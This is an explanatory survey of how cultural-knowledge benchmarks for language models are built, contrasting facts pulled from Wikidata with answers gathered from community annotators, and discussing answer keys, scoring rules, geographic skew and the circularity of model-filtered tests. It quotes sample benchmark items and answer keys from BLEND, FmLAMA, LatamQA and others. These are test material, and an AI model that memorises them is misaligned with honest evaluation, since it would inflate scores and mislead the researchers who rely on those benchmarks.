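# Cultural facts from communities and from knowledge graphs as tests of language models

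## What counts as a cultural fact, and how it becomes a test question

A cultural knowledge test measures how well a language model answers questions about how a particular group of people lives. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text. The test questions may be about a country's national parks, the author of a famous novel or the snacks that small children eat. The test also needs an answer key, which lists the answers accepted as correct for each question, and a scoring rule for comparing the model's replies with the key.

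Researchers often call the answer key the "ground truth". One way to compile it is to ask people who belong to the culture, which yields community-sourced facts. Another is to query a database where other people have already recorded the facts, usually the openly editable Wikidata. *CULTUREMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 375 papers on culture and language technology, found that dataset builders now rarely rely on a single method.

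A cultural fact is a statement that the test treats as true about the practices, objects, people or institutions of a group, usually a country. The statement may be false, and some members of the group may disagree with it.

### Documented facts and everyday practice

Reference works record some cultural facts, such as who wrote a novel, when a war began or where a dish comes from. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) introduced XNationQA, a multiple-choice test made entirely of such facts. The test uses English Wikipedia's lists of leaders, national parks, UNESCO sites and wars for nine countries. The year a leader was born, the year a war started or the region a park lies in comes from Wikidata, with gaps filled by hand. The 1,760 people, places and wars on the lists yielded 49,280 questions in seven languages.

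Other facts are common knowledge within a community, but hardly anyone writes them down. Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) built *BLEND* to test this everyday knowledge, with questions such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" They argue that sources like Wikipedia seldom contain the answers, especially for countries with little presence online. Unlike a question about a birth year, such a question also has no single right answer, because two parents in the same town may name different snacks and both be right.

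The difference between the two kinds depends less on the topic than on whether a published record exists. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026), a project on Latin America, instructed a language model to write questions about traditions, popular symbols and local practices using only what a Spanish Wikipedia article explicitly states. A custom such as a village festival can therefore enter the test, but only if an article describes it.

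Values and opinions are separate from cultural knowledge. Chakraborty and colleagues sort the field into nine "cultural capabilities", and they distinguish cultural knowledge from predicting how a population would answer a values questionnaire and from behaving in line with a culture's values. Which foods a kosher diet prohibits can be a knowledge question because it has a correct answer. Whether people ought to follow religious dietary rules is a question of values, so a knowledge test has no correct answer to score against, though a survey can report how opinions are distributed.

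### A dish in Wikidata

Wikidata is a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. Each thing has its own page, called an item, and each link is a triple made up of a subject, a property and an object. The Wikimedia Foundation, the organisation behind Wikipedia, launched Wikidata in October 2012. By October 2026, Wikidata held more than 123 million entries.

Bouillabaisse, the fish stew from the south of France, is one such item. One triple links it to the class of dishes (bouillabaisse, instance of, dish) and another links it to a country (bouillabaisse, country of origin, France). The middle term is the property, and Wikidata gives each property a number, such as P495 for "country of origin". The item is language-neutral, and editors attach labels to it so that "bouillabaisse" in English, "буйабес" in Russian and "ブイヤベース" in Japanese all lead to the same page and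 the same triples. They can also attach a reference to a triple, citing a published source that supports it, such as a cookbook or an encyclopedia. If two sources disagree, editors can keep both triples and mark one as preferred.

Some dishes are linked to a country less directly. In *Does Mapo Tofu Contain Coffee?*, Zhou, Karidi and colleagues (2024) link mapo tofu to China through Chinese cuisine. They collected thousands of dishes in this way for a test called FmLAMA. Its questions come from sentence templates such as "X is a dish made with Y", where X is a dish and Y is an ingredient that Wikidata lists under the property "has part(s)". The model ranks candidate ingredients and scores well if it puts the ones in Wikidata near the top.

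### A question for five people

BLEND covers 16 countries and regions in 13 languages, and its answers come from annotators (people who write, answer or check test questions). For each question, Myung and colleagues normally asked five native speakers from that country or region, who each gave one to three short answers. Reviewers from the same country then removed answers that made no sense, merged different wordings of the same answer and counted how many people gave each one. When asked what South Korean school cafeterias commonly serve, four people mentioned kimchi and three mentioned rice.

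These counts form the answer key, but how much of it is used depends on the scoring rule. In the short-answer version of BLEND, a reply is correct if any annotator gave it, so "kimchi" and "rice" are both correct. In the multiple-choice version, only "kimchi" is correct because it got the most votes, and the wrong options are answers that people in other countries gave to the same question.

The two routes can produce very different questions about the same food, such as the taco. The first two questions below illustrate what triples about the taco would produce. The other two come from BLEND.

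| Question | Where the key comes from | What the key contains |
|---|---|---|
| Which country does the taco come from? | A triple with the property "country of origin" | Mexico |
| What is a taco made with? | Triples with the property "has part(s)" | The ingredients that editors have listed |
| What street food do people from Mexico like to eat? | Annotators from Mexico | Mainly tacos (5 votes), quesadillas (3) and tamales (2) |
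| What street food do people from the US like to eat? | Annotators from the United States | Hot dogs (4 votes), hamburger (1), tacos (1) |

The database lists the taco as a Mexican dish, but BLEND also accepts it as an answer about the United States because one American annotator named it. In Azerbaijan, all the votes went to the doner kebab, which most accounts trace to Turkey, so a search by country of origin would not return it as Azerbaijani. Database triples of this sort record where a dish comes from and what goes into it, while the annotators report what people around them eat, so a model could easily answer one kind of question correctly and not the other.

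Wikidata is also the work of a crowd. Volunteers write it, anyone may edit it, and automated programs copy much of its content in bulk from other databases. But a Wikidata editor records what a published source states, and may never have tasted the dish or visited the country, whereas a BLEND annotator answers from personal experience and cites nothing. The editor also has to fit each fact to a property approved by the community, so a fact for which no property exists, such as what preschool children eat between meals, has no obvious place in Wikidata. *An Introduction to Wikidata* reports, from research published in 2018, that more than half of Wikidata's users had set English as their default language, while Myung and colleagues chose BLEND's annotators because they spoke the local language.

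### What a missing answer means

Suppose that Wikidata lists two ingredients for a stew and a model names a third. Whether the model has made a mistake depends on how one reads the gap in the database. Under the closed-world assumption, a statement that is missing from the database is false. Under the open-world assumption it is merely unknown. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) puts the difference formally. Let K be the set of triples in the database and Kⁱ the set that an ideal, complete database would contain. For a triple ⟨s, p, o⟩ of subject, property and object, the closed-world assumption is:

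⟨s, p, o⟩ ∉ K ⇒ ⟨s, p, o⟩ ∉ Kⁱ

The open-world assumption rejects this inference. A triple that is not in K may or may not be in Kⁱ.

According to *Negative Statements Considered Useful* (2020), early databases usually followed the closed-world rule, under which a statement missing from the database counts as false. This is reasonable for an airline's passenger list, where somebody without a record has no seat. The open-world rule, under which a missing statement may be true or false, has become standard for knowledge graphs because no one expects them to be complete. *Machine Knowledge* (2020) gives the example of a database that holds 500 songs by Bob Dylan. If asked whether Dylan wrote the anthem of Vanuatu, the database has to return "maybe" unless it also names the real composer or holds some other fact that rules Dylan out. Under intermediate rules, some parts of a database count as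 complete and the rest do not.

A scoring rule usually has to mark an answer right or wrong, so in practice it treats any answer missing from the source as wrong (the closed-world assumption), even though the source is open-world and may be incomplete. Zhou and colleagues give the example of frico, an Italian cheese dish. Wikidata lists its ingredient as cheese, but they say mozzarella or feta would also be valid, and an exact-match rule rejects both. Dishes in FmLAMA have an average of only 2.04 ingredients, very few for a recipe. As a partial remedy, Zhou and colleagues told evaluators reviewing the best-scoring model's replies to accept reasonable substitutes and traditional ingredients that Wikidata omits.

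Community-sourced answer keys have the same weakness, although the literature on the two assumptions deals with databases. Five annotators giving up to three answers each cannot name every street food in Mexico, and BLEND's short-answer rule counts any food they left out as wrong. Annotators could, however, mark a question "not applicable to our culture", which explicitly records that it has no answer. Wikidata editors can similarly state that a property has no value for an item, for example that Australia shares a land border with no other country.

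### The country as a stand-in for a culture

Both routes require assigning each fact to a culture, and nearly all tests do this by country. *DLAMA* (2023), for example, uses the member states of the Arab League to represent Arab cultures, and its queries about people include only citizens of the chosen countries. Zhou and colleagues sort dishes by country of origin and drop any dish that has more than one. BLEND is somewhat finer-grained, with separate entries for West Java, Assam and Northern Nigeria, but most of its 16 units are countries.

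Dataset builders sort cultural facts by country largely because it is convenient. Wikidata already has properties for a dish's origin, a person's citizenship and a building's location, so a query can filter on them. Researchers who recruit annotators can ask where they have lived. Myung and colleagues required annotators to have spent more than half their lives in the country, except for North Korea, where few candidates were available. According to Chakraborty and colleagues, such coarse proxies let dataset builders work at a larger scale but lose some of the precision that social science frameworks could offer. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026) reviews over 50 papers and accepts that proxies are to some extent unavoidable, but warns that a test can look cross-cultural while covering only a small part of culture. People within one country also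 differ by region, religion and much else. Sorting by country still makes it possible to compare facts from communities with facts from knowledge graphs.

### Coverage, geographic skew and reliability

Coverage, which database researchers also call recall, is the share of the relevant true facts that a source contains. In the notation above, it is the proportion of Kⁱ that K captures for a given topic. Nobody has a complete list of a country's dishes or customs, so researchers can seldom calculate coverage directly, but they can see what one source adds to another. In *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*, Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues (2025) first gathered items for 29 countries from Wikidata, because it was cheap, and had a language model propose more. They then asked people in nine of those countries about food, clothing and festivals, and obtained roughly 200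 new items per topic.

Geographic skew is the over- or under-representation of countries or regions relative to a stated baseline. The baseline matters because a source can look balanced by number of countries but skewed by population. *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge* (2025) describes a collection of culturally significant Wikidata items with images, in which Germany has 332,650 items and India has 29,574. Germany has about eleven times as many items as India, although India has roughly seventeen times as many people. Community-sourced tests can set equal quotas, as BLEND does with 500 questions per country or region, but the choice of countries still introduces skew.

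Reliability is how far the answers in a key are correct and would be the same if other editors or other members of the culture had compiled it. For a documented fact, one can check the reference. For everyday practice, the nearest equivalent is to measure how often independent annotators from one culture give the same answer. In BLEND, the most popular answer to a question received 3.16 votes out of five on average, so nearly two people in five did not mention it. Some of that disagreement may be error and some surely reflects real differences in what people in a country do, but one cannot tell from the vote counts alone how much is due to each.

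## How cultural facts are extracted from Wikidata

Anyone can search Wikidata with SPARQL, a query language in which the user writes a triple with a part left blank and gets back every item that fits. To list Italian dishes, for example, the user requests all items that are an instance of "dish" and have Italy as their country of origin. Such a query can return thousands of facts in moments and costs almost nothing.

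The raw list cannot serve as an answer key because some of its statements are wrong, some concern things that few people would call cultural, and many involve items that have no name in the language of the test. Four teams dealt with these problems in different ways, and what each test measures depends heavily on which statements its builders discarded. A fifth team instead used Wikidata to look up the dishes, books and songs that a model mentions in free text.

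### Facts about people and places

Before *DLAMA*, the standard fact sets took only those Wikidata triples that matched the summary of an English Wikipedia article, and more than half of their facts concerned Western countries. *DLAMA* instead took its facts directly from Wikidata. It paired a group of Western countries separately with the Arab League, 13 countries in East and Southeast Asia, and 12 in South America, and applied the same procedure to both groups in each pair. Its questions are sentences with a gap, such as "The capital of England is ...", and the model ranks the possible answers.

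The procedure starts with one query for each of the 20 supported properties. Each query keeps only people who are citizens of the chosen countries and places located in them. This excludes anyone whose citizenship no editor has recorded, as well as every fact outside the 20 properties. The researchers took all the properties from an older test so that they could compare results. The properties include place of birth, native language, occupation, record label, capital and sister city, but none covers what people eat, wear or celebrate.

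The next step sorts the triples by the length of the Wikipedia article about their subject. For each property and each group of countries, at most 1,000 triples go into the test.

A further query collects every object that Wikidata lists for each subject. The first query covers only Arab countries, so for a singer who is a citizen of both Morocco and France, it returns only Morocco. Without the further query, a model that answered "France" would be marked wrong. Earlier tests accepted only one answer per question.

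The procedure then drops every triple unless both its subject and its object have labels in both test languages. These languages are Arabic and English for the first pair, Korean and English for the second, and Spanish and English for the third. The rule ensures that a model gets the same questions in both languages. It also means that a Lebanese musician whom editors have named only in Arabic is left out of even the Arabic questions, for lack of an English label. The rule seems most likely to drop facts known mainly inside a culture.

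An optional last step adds broader answers to the answer key. Wikidata gives the official language of Australia as English but that of the United States as American English, so a model that answered "English" for both would be marked wrong on the United States. The procedure therefore follows the "subclass of" links upwards and accepts English for both. Places of birth also vary in how specific they are. Paris Hilton's is New York City, whereas Donald Trump's is Jamaica Hospital Medical Center, so for Trump the expanded key also accepts Queens, New York City, New York State and the United States. One Arabic-language model scored 26.6 per cent on the Arab facts without the broader answers and 33.6 per cent with them.

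The expansion only goes from specific answers to more general ones. Someone who speaks American English also speaks English, but the entry "English" does not show which variety a person speaks. A model is therefore marked wrong if it gives a correct answer that is more specific than the one in Wikidata.

The finished test has 78,259 triples: 24,535 for the Arab and Western pair, 27,067 for the Asian and Western pair, and 26,657 for the South American and Western pair. The cap of 1,000 keeps the two halves of a pair equal in size only where Wikidata has enough facts about both. For the property "record label" in the Arab and Western pair, the Western half reaches the cap, but the Arab half has only 166 triples.

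### Article length as a stand-in for validity

Many Wikidata statements have no reference, so references alone cannot separate good triples from bad ones. *DLAMA* uses the length of the subject's Wikipedia article instead, on the reasoning that people who write a long article consider its subject important and will take care to keep it accurate. If several language editions have an article on the subject, *DLAMA* uses the longest. Length seemed better than the number of visits because an article about someone from an under-represented group may be long even if few people read it. The software can also sort by the number of edits.

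The weakest step in the argument is the last, from an accurate article to an accurate answer key. Length may well be a sign of attention, and attention may well make an article more accurate. But the answer key comes from the Wikidata item, which people can edit separately from the article, so a carefully maintained biography can have an item that gives the wrong native language. The ranking also applies to subjects, not individual statements, so it cannot be used to separate reliable claims about a famous singer from doubtful ones.

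The filter also checks validity unevenly. It removes triples only where there are more than 1,000 candidates, so the check is weakest where Wikidata has the fewest triples. For "record label", none of the 166 Arab triples was removed for having a short article, while the Western triples were filtered by article length.

Measuring length in bytes adds a smaller distortion. Wikipedia's encoding uses one byte for most Latin letters, two for Arabic letters and three for Korean syllables, so two articles of the same size can contain different amounts of text.

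Choosing subjects with the longest Wikipedia articles probably makes the test easier than a random sample of Wikidata would, because language models are trained partly on Wikipedia, which contains more text about those subjects. *DLAMA* states that some of its facts may be inaccurate or incomplete because there were too many to review by hand.

### From a dish to a question

Wikidata classifies food less tidily than it does people and places. A query for direct instances of "dish" finds bouillabaisse but misses blanquette de veau, a veal stew that Wikidata records as a subclass of stew, which is a subclass of dish. For FmLAMA, Zhou and colleagues therefore accepted every item that leads to "dish" through one or more "instance of" or "subclass of" links.

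Each item then needed a country, either its own country of origin or, as with mapo tofu, the country of its cuisine. Dishes with neither were excluded, as were dishes with more than one country of origin. This ties each dish to a single country, but it removes food that neighbouring countries share, which is much of what people eat in regions such as the eastern Mediterranean.

A dish cannot be used for a question if no editor has listed its ingredients under "has part(s)". Some editors record ingredients under a different property, "made from material". The team collected these too but did not use them in its experiments.

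FmLAMA's stated size of 33,600 dishes overstates the number of distinct dishes, because it counts a dish once for every language in which it has an entry, and the dataset covers 250 languages. English has the most entries, 2,804, and the main experiment in English used 1,549 dishes from 14 countries. Entries list 2.04 ingredients on average, but 18,546 of them, more than half, list only one.

Beef bourguignon, a French stew, passes every step. It is item Q1022124, a chain of links leads from it to "dish", its only country of origin is France, and it has three listed parts. It then becomes a separate entry in each language, including these four:

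| Language | Name of the dish | Ingredients in the key |
|---|---|---|
| English | beef bourguignon | red wine, beef, broth |
| Spanish | Boeuf bourguignon | vino tinto, carne de res, caldo |
| Korean | 뵈프 부르기뇽 | 맑은국, 적포도주, 쇠고기 |
| Chinese | 红酒炖牛肉 | 清汤, 红葡萄酒, 牛肉 |

The English entry yields the sentence "Beef bourguignon is a dish made with ..." and four other wordings of the same statement. The model ranks all the ingredients that occur in the dishes under test. Suppose that it puts beef first, onion second, red wine third, carrot fourth and broth fifth. At each rank where a correct ingredient appears, one works out what share of the list so far is correct, and then averages these shares over the three ingredients:

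average precision = ⅓ × (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/5) ≈ 0.76

A perfect ranking would score 1. This model scores almost 0.25 lower because of onion and carrot, which most cooks put in the stew but the Wikidata entry omits.

The name of the dish can also reveal answers. "Beef bourguignon" contains one of the three ingredients, and the Chinese name, which literally means "red wine stewed beef", contains two. A model can therefore earn part of its score from the name alone, and how much depends on the language. To compare languages, Zhou and colleagues restricted the test to dishes with labels in all six languages of their experiment, but the names can still reveal more in one language than in another.

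### A walk down the class hierarchy

FmLAMA starts from a single class. Kannen, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Aesthetics*, wanted a much wider collection for CUBE, a test of models that generate images from a written description. It covers the cuisine, landmarks and art of Brazil, France, India, Italy, Japan, Nigeria, Turkey and the United States. The team used a copy of Wikidata from April 2024 and picked by hand a set of general classes, called root nodes, from which a program worked its way down:

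1. Take the root nodes as the current set.
2. For each node in the current set, find its children, meaning all items that are an instance of it (P31) or a subclass of it (P279).
3. If a child has a country of origin (P495) or a country (P17), add it to the collection and do not follow that branch any further.
4. If a child has neither property, put it in the next set.
5. Make the next set the current one and return to step 2, stopping after four rounds, or "hops".

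Starting from "dish", the program finds biryani in the first round and collects it because it has a country of origin. It also finds bread, which has no country of origin because people bake it almost everywhere, so bread goes into the next set. In the second round, the program finds Filone, an Italian loaf, among bread's children. The program found most items in the second and third rounds, and few new ones after the fourth.

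The collection misses items for which no editor has recorded a country, however typical of a place they may be. Because of step 3, it can also miss the kinds listed beneath an item that has a country. If pizza has Italy as its country of origin, the program collects pizza but ignores the kinds of pizza listed beneath it, unless another path leads to them. A style of pizza that developed in the United States could therefore be missed even if its own entry gives the right country.

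The choice of root nodes matters at least as much. Cuisine has three, art has seven and landmarks have 39, including "building", "bridge", "skyscraper", "cemetery" and "nightclub". For a building, the property "country" records only where it stands, so the program collects the Eiffel Tower along with any office block in France that has a Wikidata entry.

The walk produced about 500,000 entries, which Kannen and colleagues considered too noisy to use. They used GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, to check whether each entry belonged to the given country and category, and removed those that didn't pass. They then used GPT-4 to critique the remaining lists and add popular items that were missing. About 300,000 entries remained after these additions, so the filter must have removed at least 200,000.

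The full collection is used to measure how varied a model's images are. To test whether a model can depict a particular thing, the team drew a smaller set of about 1,000 items that had many Google results for a user in the country concerned. Common words in an item's name can inflate this measure of popularity. Japan Monkey Park had 75.9 million results, largely because its name contains "monkey", and the Van Museum in Turkey had 35.5 million because of "van". Annotators from each culture removed such items from the smaller set, along with any that were not visually distinctive.

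### Articles in place of triples

A Wikidata triple can record that a dish comes from Peru, but not what the dish means to Peruvians. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* introduces LatamQA, a test that takes its answers from the text of Wikipedia articles and uses Wikidata mainly to sort those articles by topic.

For each of 20 Latin American countries or territories, a program collected the articles in the Wikipedia category "Cultura de ..." ("Culture of ...") and its subcategories, through five levels. Below that, articles had less and less to do with the country's culture. Subcategories quickly stray from the topic, for example from culture to language to Spanish grammar. A sociologist therefore reviewed the main subcategories and removed those that did not fit, such as the one on the Spanish language in general and those listing a school's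 former pupils. This left 154,000 articles.

A second filter worked on individual articles. The team tagged 500 of them by hand as culturally relevant, merely descriptive or irrelevant. Descriptive articles consist mostly of lists and technical details, such as the songs on an album or a footballer's transfer dates. A small language model trained on these examples then sorted the rest. When it marked an article as relevant, it was right 87.5 per cent of the time.

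The team uses Wikidata at this stage to sort the articles by topic. Every article has a matching Wikidata item, which records the type of thing the article is about. The collection contained 2,169 types. Qwen3-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, assigned each type to one of ten cultural elements, including food and drink, dialect, place names and religious celebrations, and people quickly checked the result. The elements come from research on film subtitles. The team uses them to report scores by topic, and they do not affect the answers.

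Another language model, gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI, wrote the questions. The team tried five sets of instructions, each based on a different definition of culture, and the sociologist chose the set that produced the clearest and most relevant questions. The chosen instructions were to pick the most widely recognised cultural element in the article, so the model probably passed over lesser-known customs in the same text. One of the questions is which day of the month people in Argentina, Uruguay, Brazil and Paraguay traditionally eat gnocchi (the 29th).

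The same model then wrote three wrong options for each question. Its instructions included several possible ways to make them tempting, such as borrowing a name or date from elsewhere in the article, swapping cause and effect, or naming a related tradition from the same region.

The two versions of *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* give different sizes for LatamQA. The version published in workshop proceedings in March 2026 gives about 23,000 questions and about 23,000 articles. The longer version gives more than 26,000 questions from 26,000 articles in its abstract, but 23,499 questions in its list of contributions. The best figure for the number of questions is 23,499, since it is exact and consistent with the published version. The larger number probably refers to articles, because a breakdown by country gives a total of 26,213 articles.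 The country counts add up to 30,001, which makes sense if an article about, say, both Argentina and Uruguay appears under each but counts once in the total. Neither version explains why about 2,700 articles have no question.

### Looking up what a model has written

All four tests fix the questions and answers in advance. In *MAKIEval*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) let the model write first and used Wikidata afterwards. A typical prompt asks for about 50 words on a person from a given country having dinner. Others mention only a name common in that country, or give no hint of a culture. The prompts cover six topics (food, beverages, clothing, books, music and transport), 19 countries and regions and 13 languages, and each model answered every prompt 500 times.

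GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then picked out the relevant words in each text, such as the names of dishes. A program searched for each name among Wikidata's labels and alternative names in the language of the prompt, and tried English if it found nothing. Many names are ambiguous. "Lemon", for example, is both a fruit and the title of a film. For every candidate, the program therefore followed the links "instance of", "subclass of" and "part of" upwards and kept the item if a path reached a suitable category, such as food. If no candidate reached one, it marked the name as unresolved. For each item it kept, the program retrieved the country of origin or, for books and music, the nationality of the author or performer. In all, the lookup matched 24,042 entities.

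From these matches, Zhao and colleagues calculated four measures. Diversity is the number of different items that a model mentions. Specificity is the share of them that Wikidata associates with the country in the prompt. Consensus compares the items Q that a model mentions in two languages, A and B:

consensus(A, B) = |Q_A ∩ Q_B| / |Q_A ∪ Q_B|

If a model's English texts about dinner in China mention dumplings, rice and tofu, and its Chinese texts mention dumplings, tofu, hotpot and congee, two of the five items appear in both languages, so the consensus is 0.4. Wikidata allows this comparison without translation, because the English and Chinese words for dumplings lead to the same item.

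The fourth measure, granularity, distinguishes specific references such as "spaghetti" from general ones such as "pasta dishes". The researchers had hoped to derive granularity from Wikidata's class hierarchy but found the hierarchy too inconsistent across languages and cultures, so they used GPT-4o-mini instead.

FmLAMA uses Wikidata as an answer key, so it marks a model wrong for naming an ingredient that is missing from Wikidata. MAKIEval instead uses Wikidata as a lookup table and doesn't count dishes without an entry, so a model gets no credit for describing an obscure local speciality that Wikidata lacks. Zhao and colleagues report that incomplete or inaccurate data were rare in practice and had little effect on the results.

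Relying on origin seems a more serious limitation. If a model writes that a person from the United States had tacos for dinner, its specificity for the United States falls because Wikidata lists the taco as Mexican, even though BLEND accepts tacos as an answer about the United States.

### When a language model filters or writes the test

CUBE, LatamQA and MAKIEval all use a language model for part of the work, so they can be criticized as circular. A cultural test is supposed to reveal what models do not know. If a model decides what goes into the test, the items it does not know are the most likely to be left out, and the test will make models look better informed than they are.

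CUBE is the clearest case. Suppose that people in one part of Nigeria eat a stew that has a correct Wikidata entry but little written about it online. When GPT-4 Turbo has to decide whether the stew belongs to Nigerian cuisine, it may well answer "no", which removes the stew from the dataset. GPT-4 is unlikely to restore it in the next step, because it can add only dishes that it knows. CUBE tests image generators rather than GPT-4, but these models also learn from material on the web, so they are likely to have many of the same gaps. Kannen and colleagues acknowledge the problem, writing that their approach "risks ingraining biases that may already exist within these tools".

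The charge has less force against LatamQA's questions. The model that wrote them worked from the article, so it could ask about things it would have got wrong without it. It still chose which element of the article counted as widely recognised, and it wrote the wrong options. One question asks in which Mexican state the memela, a thick maize cake with toppings, is a traditional dish, and the key says Puebla. Memelas are just as traditional in neighbouring Oaxaca. A model following the instruction to find a tempting alternative from the same region could easily offer Oaxaca as a wrong answer, and a test-taker who knows Mexican food well would then have two correct options. The team also mentions that relying on a single model may introduce a preference bias. GPT-4.1-mini, one of the models it tested, comes from the same company as the model that wrote the questions.

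MAKIEval tests seven systems, including GPT-4o-mini, and also uses GPT-4o-mini to extract the entities from every system's texts and judge how specific those entities are. If GPT-4o-mini fails to recognise a Thai dish in another model's text, that model loses credit for including it.

Researchers usually defend these methods by pointing out that people checked the results. Two experts rated 100 LatamQA questions and found 98 culturally relevant. The team also compared 100 answers with the articles and found none that the model had made up. For MAKIEval, one native speaker each of English, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi reviewed the extraction on 300 sentences. Annotators from all eight countries screened CUBE's smaller set.

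These checks are worth having, but the samples are small. If 3 per cent of LatamQA's 23,499 answers, or about 700, were invented, a random sample of 100 would still contain none of them about one time in twenty. Comparing an answer with its article also cannot show whether the article is right, or whether a "wrong" option is also true.

More importantly, the objection concerns items that a model removed, and most of the checks looked at items it kept. The check of LatamQA's article filter is a partial exception, because the 500 hand-tagged articles included irrelevant ones. The filter separated these from the rest with 97.8 per cent accuracy. For CUBE, people from the eight countries could review a few hundred of the 200,000 or more entries that GPT-4 Turbo rejected. They could then estimate how many real dishes, garments and monuments the filter had removed, and whether Nigeria had lost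 a larger share than France.

DLAMA and FmLAMA avoid the problem because their facts were selected by fixed rules rather than a language model, but neither procedure has a way to detect absurd entries. Kannen and colleagues recommend supplementing knowledge bases with facts gathered by communities, and point to World Wide Dishes, a community-led collection of food images from around the world.

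## How cultural facts are collected from people

Some researchers collect cultural facts by asking people the same questions in every country they study. Others have people write questions that a language model is likely to get wrong, and others collect what people have already posted online. In some of the newest projects, speakers write the test for their own language and become co-authors of the paper. The method determines who picks the topics, who checks the answers and whether researchers can compare countries.

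### The same questions for every country

BLEND is based on a questionnaire. Myung and colleagues asked at least two people from each of the 16 countries and regions to write 10 to 15 questions on each of six topics: food, sport, family, education, holidays and leisure, and working life. They told the writers to ask about their own culture, avoid plain factual questions, and turn any yes-or-no question into an open one. They also told them to avoid stereotyped questions, such as who is mainly responsible for looking after the children.

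The team then removed duplicates and any question that could apply to only one country, for example because it contained a local name. This left 500 templates, from 63 on family to 105 on food. The team replaced "your country" in each template with the name of each country or region, and native speakers then translated the questions. BLEND asks the 500 questions about 16 places, in two languages for all but the United States and the United Kingdom, which makes 15,000 short-answer questions.

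Shared templates let researchers compare countries, but they limit the questions researchers can ask. A question about which holiday brings the whole family together works everywhere, and the answers included Bihu in Assam and Novruz in Azerbaijan. A question about how people celebrate Bihu would not pass the filter. Some templates also do not fit certain places well. When asked for the most popular indoor sport, three annotators in Ethiopia did not know and one said boxing. In Northern Nigeria, one person said football and another said riddles.

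Translation can also change a question. One template asks which perk employees value most. The North Korean version asks which of three things workers value most: social provisions, commendations or holidays at a rest home. The translator probably had good reason to adapt the question, since "perk" implies an employer who competes for staff. But the North Korean annotators all chose answers from that list, while the other annotators answered freely.

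### From template to answer key

Another template asks which language other than English is taught in schools in your country. Annotators had to answer briefly, in their own language and without using a search engine or an AI system. The guidelines stated that no answer was correct or incorrect. Annotators could answer that they did not know, but the guidelines warned that the researchers might reject their work if they did so too often, which gave unsure annotators a reason to guess.

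When someone did not know an answer, the team discarded the response and asked for another, until it had five valid responses or more than five people had said they did not know. For half of the 16 places, the team could not find annotators on a crowdsourcing platform and recruited five people directly, so a single person's habits could influence the answer key for the whole questionnaire.

Once the local reviewers had cleaned up and merged the answers, they translated everything into English. The key for the language question includes these entries:

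| Country or region | Answers and votes |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | French 5, Spanish 3, German 2 |
| Greece | German 5, French 5, Greek 1 |
| Azerbaijan | Russian 5, German 2, French 1 |
| Northern Nigeria | Hausa 4, Arabic 4 |
| China | Chinese 4 |

People evidently understood the question in two ways. Most annotators in Britain, Greece and Azerbaijan named foreign languages, while those in China named the language schools teach in. Both readings are reasonable, but the answer key for China includes only the second. A model that answered "Japanese" or "Russian" for China would be marked wrong, although some Chinese schools teach these languages.

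The answer key also depends on which answers reviewers merge. Suppose two people say "fruit", two say "mango" and one says "rice". If the reviewer merges "mango" into "fruit", "fruit" wins with four votes. Otherwise, "fruit" and "mango" tie. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026), which extended BLEND to 33 pairings of a language with a place, told reviewers to keep general and specific answers separate.

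The extension reused the original questions. Native speakers in the added places, including Japan, Bulgaria and the Basque Country, supplied new answers but did not choose the questions. For example, a question about snacks for American schoolchildren became one about Australian schoolchildren.

### Wrong options that may be right

Each multiple-choice question in BLEND lists the most popular local answer with three answers from other countries. Using other countries' answers as the wrong options saved Myung and colleagues work and made those options plausible, because each is correct elsewhere.

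The procedure first removes unsuitable questions, such as those that any country's annotators marked "not applicable". The candidates for wrong options are all answers that got at least two votes in another country. GPT-4 compares each candidate with the target country's answers, and the procedure excludes any candidate that means the same as one of those answers or is a broader or narrower term for one. If fewer than three candidates remain, GPT-4 invents the rest.

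The block therefore covers only the answers that about five people happened to give. The British annotators named French, Spanish and German as school languages. Under the published rules, a question about Britain could offer French as the correct answer and Russian (from Azerbaijan), Chinese (from North Korea) and Arabic (from Iran) as wrong ones. Some British schools teach those three languages too, so all four options would be correct.

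A well-informed test-taker would still pick French, because far more British pupils learn it. The problem is worse when the top answer has little support. Kebabs, burgers, and fish and chips tied as British street food with two votes each. When answers tie, the program writes separate versions of the question, each with a different correct answer. Churros got three votes in Spain. If no British annotator mentioned them, they could appear as a wrong option in the British question, even though many British markets sell them.

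The procedure also gives some questions more weight than others. When there are more than three possible wrong options, the program writes a separate question for every combination of three, so six wrong options yield 20 questions. This is how 500 templates grew into 37,557 multiple-choice questions. Holidays and leisure account for only 500 of the 1,942 questions about the United States but 2,135 of the 3,699 about Iran, so a model's average for Iran depends largely on that topic.

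*CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang et al., 2024) criticises BLEND because nobody checked the finished questions. Ousidhoum and colleagues later added such a check, in which native speakers reviewed each multiple-choice question with its options. They flagged a question for removal if more than one option was correct, and could propose a better answer if none was.

The obvious remedy for questions with two correct options is to remove them, but this tends to remove questions about habits that countries share, such as eating kebabs in the street. The remaining test concentrates on what sets countries apart, and a model could do well on it by associating each country with its best-known features.

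### Questions written to defeat a model

CulturalBench has no shared templates. Chiu and colleagues borrowed their method from safety testing, where "red teams" look for inputs that make a model misbehave. They asked people to write questions about their own culture that would be difficult for a language model. The questions went through these steps:

1. A person describes something from everyday life, for example that Singaporeans reserve a seat by leaving a packet of tissues on it.
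2. An AI helper turns the description into a question with four options, which the writer can edit.
3. The writer tries the question on a second AI system, the "verifier". The platform suggests ways to make it harder, such as negating it.
4. The researchers remove questions that do not concern any particular region. This reduced more than 3,600 questions to just over 3,000.
5. Five other people from the country or region answer each question, and may tick as many options as they think correct. They can also reply that it has no correct answer or that they do not know.
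6. A question stays only if at least four of the five agree on an option.

The result was 1,696 questions on 45 countries and regions. More than two in five of the questions that reached the annotators failed the last step. Some were probably wrong or ambiguous, while others may have applied only to part of a country. Someone from England may not be able to answer a question about a Welsh custom. The team therefore took rejected questions about the United Kingdom and the United States that most annotators could not answer and gave them to narrower groups, such as people living in Wales.

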